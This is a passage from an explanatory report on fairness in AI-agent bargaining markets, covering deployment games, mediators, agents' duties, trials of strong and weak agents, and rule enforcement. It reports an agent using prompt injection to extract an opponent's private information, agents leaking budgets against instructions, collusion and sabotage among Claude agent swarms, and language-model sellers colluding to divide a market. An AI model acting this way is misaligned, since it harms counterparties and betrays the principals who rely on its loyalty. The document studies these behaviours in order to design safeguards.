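Before any agents bargain, their principals decide which agents to send. This choice is a deployment game, because the best agent for one principal depends on what the others send. Suppose two principals bargain over the bicycle's surplus of 40, and each can send a fair agent or a hard one. Two fair agents split the surplus equally. A hard agent gets 30 from a fair one. Two hard agents reach a deal only 60% of the time, and when they do, they split the surplus equally. Each cell lists the row principal's average gain first.

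| | Other side sends a fair agent | Other side sends a hard agent |
|---|---|---|
| Send a fair agent | 20 / 20 | 10 / 30 |
| Send a hard agent | 30 / 10 | 12 / 12 |

Each principal does better by sending a hard agent, whichever kind the other sends, because a hard agent gains 30 instead of 20 against a fair agent and 12 instead of 10 against a hard one. Both principals therefore send hard agents and gain 12 each, although each would gain 20 if both sent fair agents.

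Giving the fair agent a minimum share only partly helps. If it refuses anything under a third, a hard agent can get at most 26.7, leaving the fair agent 13.3. A fair agent is then the best response to a hard one, since 13.3 is more than 12. But a hard agent is still the best response to a fair one, so the market is likely to end up with a mixture of the two. Only a minimum of one half removes the reward for sending a hard agent, but it also makes many deals fail.

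Principals may gain little from an agent that bargains hard when they can change only its instructions, which had a weak effect on bargaining in Anthropic's Project Deal. They have more to gain when they can also choose the model or its training.

In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz study the same kind of game with more realistic choices, such as which language model to pay for and which tools to give it. In one example, both sides choose between a cheap and an expensive model, and the second side can also add a tool for looking up market prices. The tool makes bargaining more efficient but gives that side more power. In equilibrium, both use cheap models, the second side adds the tool, and each gains 3.90. If both had used expensive models without the tool, they would have gained 3.91 and 4.23.

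Researchers can estimate a real deployment game by experiment. They choose a set of agents, have every pair bargain many times, and enter the average payoffs in a table like the one above. They then find an equilibrium of that table, which may be a mixture of agents, and judge each agent by its regret, which is how much a principal would lose against the equilibrium opponents by sending that agent instead of the best available one. They use the equilibrium because a simple average over all opponents would give weight to agents that no sensible principal would send.

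*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues) applied this method to nine language-model agents, along with agents trained by reinforcement learning and simple rule-based agents. The agents divided items that each side valued differently. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o best balanced total gain with freedom from envy, and were also the hardest to exploit. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More strategic guidance in the prompts reduced obvious mistakes.

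So an agent can be fair to others and still protect its own principal, at least with those models. But the table covers only the agents the researchers included. A newer model or a harder prompt could give principals a reason to switch, and the researchers would then have to estimate the table again.

### Mediators that coordinate the choice

Madmon and Tennenholtz propose that a mediator, such as the platform where agents meet, should influence which agents principals send. It could ban some agents, pay principals to choose others, or recommend a combination.

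Banning the price tool in their example raises the total gain from 7.80 to 8.47. Before the ban, each side gains 3.90, but afterward the first gains 4.62 and the second gains 3.85. Because the ban leaves the second side slightly worse off, a mediator meant to make the market fairer shouldn't judge its success by the total.

A recommendation can sometimes achieve both aims. Suppose two principals must choose a format for their agents' messages. If both choose free text, they gain 5 and 3. If both choose a structured format, they gain 3 and 5. If they choose different formats, each loses 2. The mediator flips a coin and recommends the same format to both. Neither gains by ignoring the recommendation, because that would only cause a mismatch, and each expects to gain 4. Without the mediator, one equilibrium is for both to choose at random, which gives each less than 1 on average.

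Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested mediation on data from bargaining between 13 language models. In the equilibrium without a mediator, one side used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and earned an average payoff of 0.047, while the other used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and earned 0.026.

| What the mediator does | Change in total payoff |
|---|---|
| Allows only Gemini models, except Gemini 1.5 Flash | About 11% higher |
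| Recommends pairs of models, with vouchers if both sides comply | About 30% higher |

The vouchers would cost about 10% of the original total. The ban is fragile, because leaving Gemini 1.5 Flash on the list creates another equilibrium that is worse than having no ban. Both calculations used the total as the objective, but Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a mediator could instead minimise the difference between the two payoffs or maximise their product.

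In the bicycle market, a fine of more than 10 for sending a hard agent would make the fair agent the best response to whichever agent the other side sends, so nobody would pay the fine in equilibrium. But the platform would have to be able to recognise hard agents, and a written prohibition without a sanction wouldn't change the payoffs. The platform may also have its own interests. A platform that sells Gemini models, for example, has a commercial reason to allow only those models, regardless of the effect on its users.

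Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that markets sometimes correct themselves and that a badly designed intervention can discourage new ideas or harm people outside the deal. They suggest working out when mediation is justified before imposing it and, where appropriate, requiring that it leave nobody worse off.

### What an agent owes each side

A fair agent may get its principal less from a deal, which raises the question of whether it has any right to be fair when its principal loses out. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* explains that, under the common law of US states, human agents such as estate agents owe their principals a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in the principal's interest. On one view, AI agents should do the same and press their principals' case as far as the rules allow.

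The main argument for this is that principals can't easily check what their agents give away. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a user who wants an item for less than 500 dollars. The agent finds it for 425 and 450 dollars, but pays the higher price because the agent's provider has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer, and a human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. A hidden instruction to be fair to sellers could cost the user the same 25 dollars. The other side usually has its own representative too, and market rules can protect both sides. One-sided restraint can be expensive, as it was for the bicycle seller whose honest agent left it with nothing.

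*AI Agents are not ready* argues that AI agents can't yet fulfil the fiduciary duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. Trainers, hosts, developers and users all shape what an agent does, so it isn't clear whose agent it is.

On the other view, an agent also owes the counterparty honesty and some restraint. The case for honesty is stronger, since lies can prevent worthwhile trades as well as shift money from one side to the other. In the split-the-difference auction, for example, both principals do better on average when both agents have a duty to be honest. Some tactics go well beyond hard bargaining. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, according to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026). In one, an agent tried to get private information out of its opponent by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message for the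 other model to follow.

Restraint is harder to define. It could mean leaving the other side a minimum share, or going easy only on someone with a weak agent or none. A duty of restraint costs the principal money and, unlike honesty, doesn't offset that cost by creating new trades, except where two agents that bargain hard would have failed to agree.

Lawyers already work under a compromise in the American Bar Association's model rules, which forbid them to make false statements of material fact to the other side. But according to a comment on those rules, people don't ordinarily treat statements about price or an acceptable settlement as statements of fact. The same duty would stop the bicycle seller's agent from lying about the brakes but still let it claim a minimum of 60. A stricter duty could require the agent to tell the truth about its limit or say nothing. That would work in an open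 negotiation, where an agent can decline to answer, but the equal-split rule requires every agent to report a figure.

A provider whose model represents both sides is unusually well placed to require honesty, because it can bind both agents at once. The rule would still disadvantage the provider's users whenever they met an agent from a less scrupulous competitor.

Public opinion supports parts of both views. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how appropriate various decisions were, and paid them for matching the most common answer. In the British experiment, a person or a language model divided 10 pounds with someone who had no say. Participants rated an equal split most appropriate in both cases, but they rated every split that gave the recipient between nothing and 7 pounds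 as less appropriate when the model made it.

They rated the model lower even when it divided the money equally, so part of the effect must be a dislike of handing over such decisions at all. In the American experiment, which used the ultimatum game, people found it as acceptable for a model to refuse an offer as for a person. They also found it more acceptable to refuse an offer of more than half when a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't want a model to be ungenerous, or to be so generous that it is unfair to the person it acts for.

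Those answers favour an agent that offers about half and rejects offers well below that, and the evolutionary model also favours strict receivers. But people may not send the agents they approve of. Niszczota and Antoniou point to research on self-driving cars, in which people agreed that a car should sacrifice its occupant to save a greater number of people, but didn't want to own one that would. Principals in the deployment game are in a similar position.

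Anthropic appears to be working on these questions. The *Financial Times* first reported its consultation of law firms in October 2026, and Colliander and 凤凰网 both summarise that report. The report relies on two unnamed people who know the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. According to 凤凰网's summary, the company is considering "negotiation norms" for models that deal with each other, how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of the agent on the other side.

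An agent that brings every poor offer back to its user can't credibly refuse one, because the user may decide that a 10% share is better than nothing. The signed document that Anthropic has reportedly considered could help. If it set a minimum share and the other agent could verify it, a selfish opponent would have a reason to offer that much from the start.

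## Testing the system with strong and weak agents

A minimum share or a duty of honesty helps a principal only if its agent is competent enough to use it. Some people will send better agents than others, so a market can apply the same rules to everyone and still give some users consistently worse deals. This is usually called agentic inequality, which means unequal access to AI agents and unequal results from using them. An operator can measure this inequality by running the market with strong and weak agents before real users depend on it.

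### Designing the trial

Suppose the bicycle marketplace lets people choose their own agents, and those who pay for a stronger one sell at higher prices. The stronger agents may be the cause, or the people who pay for them may own better bicycles. To tell these apart, the operator can record what each bicycle is worth to its buyer and seller, and have different agents negotiate over the same bicycle. If people take part in the test, the operator should assign the agents by lottery.

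Each agent should also play both roles against every other agent, including a copy of itself. Suppose a strong and a weak agent bargain many times over the bicycle worth 80 to the buyer and 40 to the seller, and reach these average prices.

| | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 62 | 68 |
| Weak seller | 56 | 62 |

Sellers gain 4 more than buyers even when both sides use the same agent, perhaps because of who speaks first. Replacing a weak agent with a strong one raises either side's gain by 6. Someone who tested only the strong seller against the weak buyer would see gains of 28 and 12, and might wrongly attribute the whole difference of 16 to the agents.

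Failed negotiations should count as gains of zero in the average. An agent that gains 30 in half of its negotiations and reaches no deal in the rest averages 15, so it is worth less to its principal than one that always gains 20. If the operator counts only completed deals, the first agent looks better.

Most benchmarks no longer distinguish between models once they all get nearly everything right. Bargaining tests stay useful longer because the opponents improve too, but this makes every score relative to the opponents. A model that hasn't changed can fall in the ranking as stronger opponents join, so an old model is worth keeping in the pool as a fixed point of comparison.

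Besides testing pairs of agents, the operator needs to run whole markets, where agents also choose whom to deal with and compete for the same goods. It needs to run each market several times, with the same people and items but different agents.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal came close to this design, with people's real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack, and couldn't consult the people they represented once trading began.

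Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and participants exchanged the goods afterwards. Its agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. Participants learned which market was real only after answering a survey about all four.

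The table shows how much difference it made to have Opus instead of Haiku. The last column is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
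| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both were Opus. In comparisons of the same item across markets, however, a Haiku buyer paid an estimated $2.45 more than an Opus buyer. Most of the rest of the $5.55 gap probably comes from differences in what those pairs traded.

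Relative to the average price of $20.05, the weaker model cost buyers about 12% and sellers about 13%. The two effects almost cancel when both sides have Opus, so a stronger agent mostly moves money from one person to another. The Opus agents' extra deals may also have come at other people's expense, if Opus agents reached the good deals before Haiku agents did. The four markets produced 782 deals in total. If the second all-Opus market had about as many as the first, the two mixed markets averaged about 205 each, and there is no sign that using Haiku reduced the number of deals.

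People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, a Haiku agent's purchases would have seemed unfair in one direction and its sales in the other, so the average would be close to 4 even if everybody had noticed. The parity measure that added up signed differences had the same flaw. Ignoring the sign fixes both, which for the ratings means reporting how far they are from the midpoint.

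The rankings are more informative. Twenty-eight of the people surveyed had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, and they ranked everything their agents had bought and sold in each. Seventeen preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but so could a real preference for the stronger agent's results. If 70% of people had that preference, a group of 28 would show it convincingly only about half the time. Still, 11 people were happier with the weaker agent's results, possibly because it happened to find them something they liked. An operator that relies on complaints or satisfaction scores could therefore miss a real disadvantage to people with weaker agents.

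### Whether instructions can make up for a weaker model

Some participants asked for a friendly agent, and others wanted one that would negotiate hard and start with low offers. The aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which accounted for almost all of the difference. The agents did follow their instructions. One participant asked for the style of an exasperated cowboy, and his agent kept it up throughout.

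People chose these instructions themselves, so differences between those people could hide an effect of the instructions. But Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor in Project Swap dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions.

A much larger contest suggests that better instructions can still help. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on negotiations that Michelle Vaccaro ran, in which entrants wrote and refined prompts for their agents. MIT Sloan describes the contest as a round-robin tournament with entrants from more than 40 countries. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. The entrants were trying to win, and a prompt refined for a tournament is a much stronger treatment than a passing remark in an interview. Anthropic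 also acknowledges some tension between its result and a 2025 finding by Imas, Lee and Misra that people's prompting strategies and demographic characteristics affect how well their agents perform.

So a trial should include the best prompts the operator can find as well as prompts typical of ordinary users. If it includes only ordinary prompts, the market may look fairer than it will be once a few firms find better ones for their agents.

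Project Deal has other limits. The participants were volunteers from one company who used money they had been given to trade mostly cheap things with colleagues. One of them asked his agent to be nice because he didn't want to be known as a haggler. All the agents were Claude models, and nobody had much reason to attack another agent or train one to win. The interviews took less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, so the prices people stated were only a rough guide to what things were worth to them. We can see that prices moved, but not how each deal divided the surplus.

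### A benchmark with retail prices

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) involved no real people, which allowed much tighter control. Nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen bargained over 50 real products, from electronics to cars and houses. Both agents saw the retail price, but only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Every model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, with five different buyer budgets, for a total of 20,250 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each.

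Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong agent and replaced it on one side with a weaker model to measure how much a weak agent disadvantages its user.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Discount from retail price | Average price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | — |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2% higher |
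| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 8% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 7% lower |

Sellers seem to lose far more than buyers from having a weak agent, but the set-up explains at least part of this difference. Two strong agents settle only 6.1% below the retail price, so a weak buyer that pays full price overpays by just 6.5%, while a weak seller can drop its price a long way before it reaches its cost. Project Deal had no retail prices to act as a ceiling, and buyers and sellers there lost about the same amount.

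The figures for sellers also understate the damage. Zhu and colleagues describe a seller in the bottom half of the table as earning up to 14% less, but that is the fall in price, and the seller still has to pay the same amount for the goods. If something costs 80 wholesale and would have sold for 100, selling it for 86 cuts the price by 14% and the profit by 70%.

The comparison covers only the 39 cases that all seven pairings completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so a few expensive houses probably strongly affect the last column. The discounts are a better guide to what would happen with a phone or a laptop.

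Weak agents also made mistakes largely unrelated to bargaining skill. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who wanted to spend 500 dollars on an iPhone that normally costs 1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought it for 900. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget at a rate of 11.8% and GPT-3.5 at 6.3%. OpenAI's o3 had the strongest overall record on price but went over budget at a rate of 2.7%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini, a much cheaper model.

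Some buyers' agents paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. This often happened after the seller's agent asked about the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite an instruction to keep it private unless necessary. A rich user with a careless agent could lose money this way on every purchase.

Zhu and colleagues found that discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budgets than at the lowest, and they also conclude that a generous budget makes agents bargain less hard. That doesn't quite follow, because any deal within a budget below the retail price includes a discount, however badly the agent bargains. The better comparison is between a budget equal to the retail price and one 20% above it, since neither forces a discount.

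The seller results show why failed deals have to count. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but closed few sales, while GPT-3.5 and the Qwen models closed many at thin margins. GPT-4.1 did reasonably well on both measures and made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

### Whether newer models close the gap

Yale University announced in December 2026 that an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models shows which system comes out ahead. As relayed in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement names neither the models nor the winner. Both numbers match *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, so this is probably the same research. If so, o3 won as both seller and buyer. Zhu and colleagues, using different products, prompts and rules, also found o3 strongest in both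 roles.

In three quite different set-ups, the choice of model affected who gained from a deal, but the size of the effect varied. A buyer lost 2% with retail prices and 12% without them, which suggests that the size depends on how much room there is to negotiate the price. The gap should be largest for second-hand goods, freelance work and anything else without a well-known price.

None of these trials repeats the same negotiations with successive generations of models, so they can't show directly whether the gap is shrinking. There are two reasons to expect it to shrink. Going over budget and selling below cost are failures to follow instructions, and OpenAI's newer models did both much less often than GPT-3.5 in Zhu and colleagues' test. Also, two agents that both played perfect best responses would have nothing to exploit in each other.

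But providers sell large and small models side by side, and people will keep choosing the small ones to save money. Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger versions got better deals in both roles. Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 came from the same company within a few months of each other, yet the difference between them still affected prices. A firm can also train its own agent to bargain, as in the profit-training experiments, which would open a gap between two copies of the same model. The useful comparison for a market designer is between the best and worst agents that people can use in the market today, and an operator should repeat it whenever a major new model comes out.

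### What tests of pairs miss

Some unfairness appears only when many agents interact. Anthropic warns that quirks that are harmless in a single agent might compound into bad results for a group, and it found coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in its experiments with swarms of Claude agents.

In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers released in 2025, customers' agents look for businesses, receive proposals from the businesses' agents and choose one. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality.

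Suppose one shop's agent offers the bicycle for 60 within a second and another offers it for 50 a little later. A buyer's agent that takes the first offer overpays by 10, and the cheaper shop loses the sale. The same agent might look competent in a test with only one seller. Once sellers discover the habit, their best response is to spend money on speed instead of on better offers, and small firms with slower systems will lose business even if they charge less. A rule about fair prices wouldn't prevent this, but the marketplace could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order, so that no seller gains by being first.

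Agents can also harm each other without bargaining. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) simulated four settings with shared resources and found that groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone.

An example with roads shows how that can happen. A hundred people drive to work on one of two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes, while the short road takes 0.6 minutes for each car on it. If everyone has an agent that picks the quickest route, all 100 end up on the short road, because it is never slower than the long one, and everyone takes 60 minutes. A single agent serving all of them could send 50 people down each road. Half would then arrive in 30 minutes and half in 60, for an average of 45.

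The single agent creates its own fairness problem, since half the drivers don't benefit from the improvement. It can solve this by having drivers take turns on the short road, which gives everyone an average of 45 minutes. Taking turns is no longer possible if only some of the drivers use agents. Suppose 50 people have considerate agents that always choose the long road, and the other 50 drive themselves down the short one. Total travel time falls by a quarter, but the people with agents still take 60 minutes and the others take 30. Anyone with an agent could switch it off and get to work in just under 31 minutes, so the arrangement probably wouldn't last.

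A trial with a mixed population should therefore report results separately for people who use agents and people who don't. In this example, the average travel time would look like a success. A test of any single agent would too, because adding or removing one car on the short road has little effect.

### A public baseline agent

The most direct remedy for unequal agents is to give everyone free or cheap access to a decent one. Its success depends on whether people who can afford a better agent still have a reason to buy one.

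Suppose two equally strong agents split the bicycle's surplus of 40 evenly, a strong agent gets 26 against a weak one, and the strong agent costs 5 more to use. In this deployment game, each principal does better by paying for the strong agent whatever the other does, keeping 15 instead of 14 against a strong opponent and 21 instead of 20 against a weak one. Both principals end up with 15, but they would have had 20 each if both had used the weak agent. This is an arms race, like the choice between fair and hard agents, but here the loss is the money spent on the agents.

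Now suppose a public body offers a free baseline agent that gets 18 against the strong one. Paying 5 for the strong agent would gain only 2, so nobody does it. Everyone uses the free agent and keeps 20. This helps people who couldn't afford the strong agent and saves money for everyone else.

That works for a bicycle but not for a house, where the surplus might be 40,000. If the shares stay the same, the strong agent is then worth 2,000 and still costs 5. People with money will buy it, and people who rely on the public agent will do a little worse in the deals that matter most to them. A baseline agent therefore protects people best in small, everyday trades, unless it is almost as good as the best agent on sale.

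A widely used public agent also gives its opponents a fixed target. A car dealer could run thousands of practice negotiations against it, learn which arguments make it concede, and train an agent to use them. The weaknesses that Smithline and colleagues exposed in Gemini and Claude models suggest that this is a realistic worry. Before release, the public body should have someone train an agent to beat the public one, and treat the public agent's result against that opponent as the baseline's true score. It would need to repeat this test regularly, and updating the public agent often would make practice against old versions less useful.

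### Matching agents of similar ability

To protect weak agents from strong ones, a marketplace could instead rate agents by their results, as chess federations rate players, and let each agent deal only with others of similar strength.

Matching agents by strength can block useful trades, because people trade when one has what the other wants, whatever agents they use. If half of the users have strong agents and half have weak ones, the rule blocks about half of all possible pairs. When the only person who wants the bicycle has a strong agent and the seller has a weak one, the seller loses the whole gain of 14 that an unequal deal would have brought. Matching makes more sense where there are many interchangeable partners, as with standard electronics or hotel rooms.

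Principals would also manipulate the ratings. A firm could have its agent do badly in a hundred low-value trades, drop into the weaker group, and then use its full ability in one high-value trade. Weighting each result by the size of the deal would make this more expensive. Firms could also register a new agent with no record to escape an old rating, so the marketplace would need to tie ratings to principals.

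It may be better to equalise the agents than to sort them. The marketplace could require both sides to negotiate through the same model, with each principal supplying only its limits and instructions. Project Deal suggests that this would remove most of the advantage, since aggressive instructions had little effect. The tournament suggests that some advantage would remain, because firms would put more effort into prompts once they could no longer choose the model. A shared model would also give its supplier a great deal of influence over the market.

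### Disclosing the model

People may not notice that their agent got them a poor deal, so a marketplace could require agents to disclose which model they run on. The effect depends on who receives the information.

Telling principals about their own agents is mostly harmless and could be useful. A model's name means little to most people, but the marketplace could show users how the same kind of item sold under other agents, as Anthropic did when it compared the folding bike across its markets. Some users would switch to a better agent, and providers would have a reason to improve the cheap ones. But in expensive trades, this would also speed up the arms race, because everyone would see how much the strong agent was worth.

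Telling the other side is riskier, because a seller's agent that knows it faces a weak buyer should, in theory, open with a higher price and concede more slowly. Today's agents may not be skilled enough to do this consistently, since the sellers' agents that Cosentino and colleagues told about the buyer's priorities tended to give more away. But a seller could get around that with a simple rule, such as adding 10% to the price when the buyer uses certain models. Disclosure to everyone would show sellers which models to target.

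Disclosure could help the weaker side if it could deal with someone else. A buyer whose agent reports that the seller's agent is much stronger might buy at a fixed price from another shop. To keep the sale, the seller would then have to offer something better, use a weaker agent, or lie about which agent it was using. Lying is tempting because the seller gives up nothing. A marketplace that wanted honest disclosure would need technical proof of which model was running, similar to the attestations that Xie describes, and even this would not cover the prompt, the tools or any extra training.

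The safest arrangement is probably to report results to each principal privately and keep model names from the other side. Researchers and auditors could still receive the full records.

### Whether agents could narrow existing inequalities

These trials compare strong agents with weak ones but don't include people bargaining without agents. People already bargain with very different amounts of skill, time and confidence. An agent could most help those who don't speak the seller's language well or would rather overpay than haggle.

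Suppose an experienced haggler gets 30 of the bicycle's surplus of 40 when negotiating with a novice in person. If both use agents, and the haggler can afford the stronger one, the split becomes 26 to 14. The gap between the two people falls from 20 to 12, even though their agents are unequal.

Instructions had little effect in Project Deal, which fits this hopeful view. If an agent bargains about as well when asked to be nice as when asked to be ruthless, timid people no longer get worse deals because they are timid. But some of the old differences may persist through what people tell their agents. The participants who wanted aggressive agents also named higher asking prices, and their items sold for more. Imas, Lee and Misra's finding also implies that an agent can carry some of its principal's advantages into the negotiation.

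To settle this, a trial would need some people to negotiate for themselves over the same items, with results broken down by how well they did without help. Project Deal had no such group, and neither did Zhu and colleagues' benchmark. Nearly half of the people Anthropic asked said they would pay for an agent like theirs. That shows they liked the service, but people who dislike haggling might happily pay for an agent that gets them a worse price.

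The answer will probably differ between markets. Car buyers already haggle, so even a mediocre agent could help those who do it badly. Most shops charge a fixed price, so good and bad hagglers pay the same. If agents make those prices negotiable, they will create an inequality that fixed prices had prevented.

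## Enforcing fairness rules after deployment

A trial shows how agents behave under a rule at the time of the test. Once the market is open, principals can rewrite their agents' instructions, switch models or train an agent to get around the rule. The operator therefore has to make sure that following the rule remains in the principals' interest.

### When breaking a rule pays

A self-interested agent's best response is to break a rule if the expected penalty is smaller than the gain. If *p* is the chance that the operator detects a breach, *S* is the penalty and *G* is the gain, compliance requires

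*pS* ≥ *G*.

Suppose a breach earns an agent 30 and the operator audits one trade in ten. The penalty must then exceed 300 to make breaches unprofitable on average. If the operator also takes back the 30, that counts towards the penalty, so a separate fine above 270 is enough.

This assumes that an audit always uncovers a breach. Under the equal-split rule, auditing the agents' reported limits never uncovers one, so no penalty is large enough to deter breaches. The auditor has to check a sample of principals' true values instead.

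Audits can also lead to penalties for honest agents. Suppose an audit catches 80% of breaches but wrongly flags 10% of honest trades. If one trade in ten is audited, a dishonest agent pays the penalty 8% of the time and an honest one pays it 1% of the time, so breaking the rule raises the chance of a penalty by only 7 percentage points. The penalty then has to rise to about 429 to deter breaches, and honest agents lose an average of 4.3 per trade to wrongful penalties, about a fifth of the 20 that each side gains from an honest sale of the bicycle.

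Large penalties are hard to collect, too. Someone selling a bicycle for 60 dollars may abandon the account instead of paying 300, and a compulsory deposit of 300 would exclude people with little money. If half of all trades were accurately audited, a penalty of 60 would be enough, but somebody would have to pay for the audits. The penalty also has to reach whoever sets the agent's aims. If the principal pays the fine and the agent's instructions mention only the sale price, the agent will behave as before until the principal intervenes.

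### What future trade adds

A party that expects to deal with the same partner again has more to lose by breaking a contract. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, work out when this is enough to make both sides comply. Let *R* be what a party earns per trade when both comply, *T* what it earns by breaking the contract while the other complies, and *P* what it earns per trade once both have stopped complying. Let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be how much the next trade counts compared with the present one.

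Complying every time is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). A breach is worth *T* now and *P* in every later trade, or *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Compliance therefore pays if

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If complying earns 20, a breach earns 50 and the parties never trade again afterwards, *δ* must be at least 30/50, or 0.6.

That result holds only if the operator detects every breach. If the operator detects only a fraction *p* of breaches, such as one in ten, and a party caught cheating pays the penalty and loses all future trade, the condition becomes *p*(*S* + *δR*/(1 − *δ*)) ≥ *T* − *R*. The table applies this condition to the same payoffs.

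| Weight of the next trade (*δ*) | Future trade at stake | Smallest penalty that deters a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 280 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 120 |
| 0.95 | 380 | None needed |

If *δ* is simply the chance of another trade, a value of 0.9 means the two parties expect to trade ten times in all. Someone selling a bicycle rarely trades that often with the same buyer. A marketplace can put more future trade at stake by banning a cheat from trading with anyone, but the ban does little to deter cheating if the principal can return under another name or switch to an equally good marketplace.

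### A written prohibition compared with sanctions

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same compliance condition and tests rules based on it. Two language-model sellers repeatedly chose how much of each of two goods to produce in a Cournot market, the setting in which GPT-4 agents had held back output. The sellers could collude by dividing the market, each concentrating on a different good. They ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs.

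The experiment compared three conditions. Ungoverned sellers had only the goal of maximising profit. Other sellers also had a prohibition on collusion and market division in their prompts, but nobody enforced it. The remaining sellers faced one program that checked the market's public figures against fixed thresholds and another that imposed penalties from a published schedule.

Penalties began with a warning, followed by fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of the seller's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and then a temporary suspension from the market. Warnings and suspensions expired, and two consecutive rounds of healthier market shares earned the seller a credit it could use to lower a fine. This gave sellers a reason to stop colluding, which they would not have if they faced the top fine whatever they did next. Each round, sellers received a notice of their status and how to improve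 it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe) using two measures. Concentration is the sum of the sellers' squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two sellers split a good equally and 1 when one seller supplies all of it. Specialisation measures how unevenly a seller divides its output between the goods. The researchers compared both measures with their levels in the competitive equilibrium.

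| Measure, from 90 runs in each condition | Ungoverned | Written prohibition | Monitoring and sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above equilibrium | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above equilibrium, for the more specialised seller | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

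Sanctions produced the lowest average score in all six pairings. The effect of the written prohibition depended on the model. It lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both sellers ran on Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini. In the earlier pricing experiment in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, telling agents to avoid collusion brought prices close to cost. A prohibition can therefore work, but an operator can't count on it without testing the models in its own market.

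The sanctions corrected violations more than they prevented them. The threat of a penalty was not usually enough by itself, as the program took enforcement action in 81 of the 90 runs. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average. Across all runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, suspended sellers 12 times and granted 30 credits, of which sellers used 24.

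The design also leaves the cause of the improvement uncertain. Sellers under sanctions received new advice every round, while those with the prohibition received the same text each time. None of the three conditions gave sellers the advice without the fines, so the advice may have caused some of the improvement.

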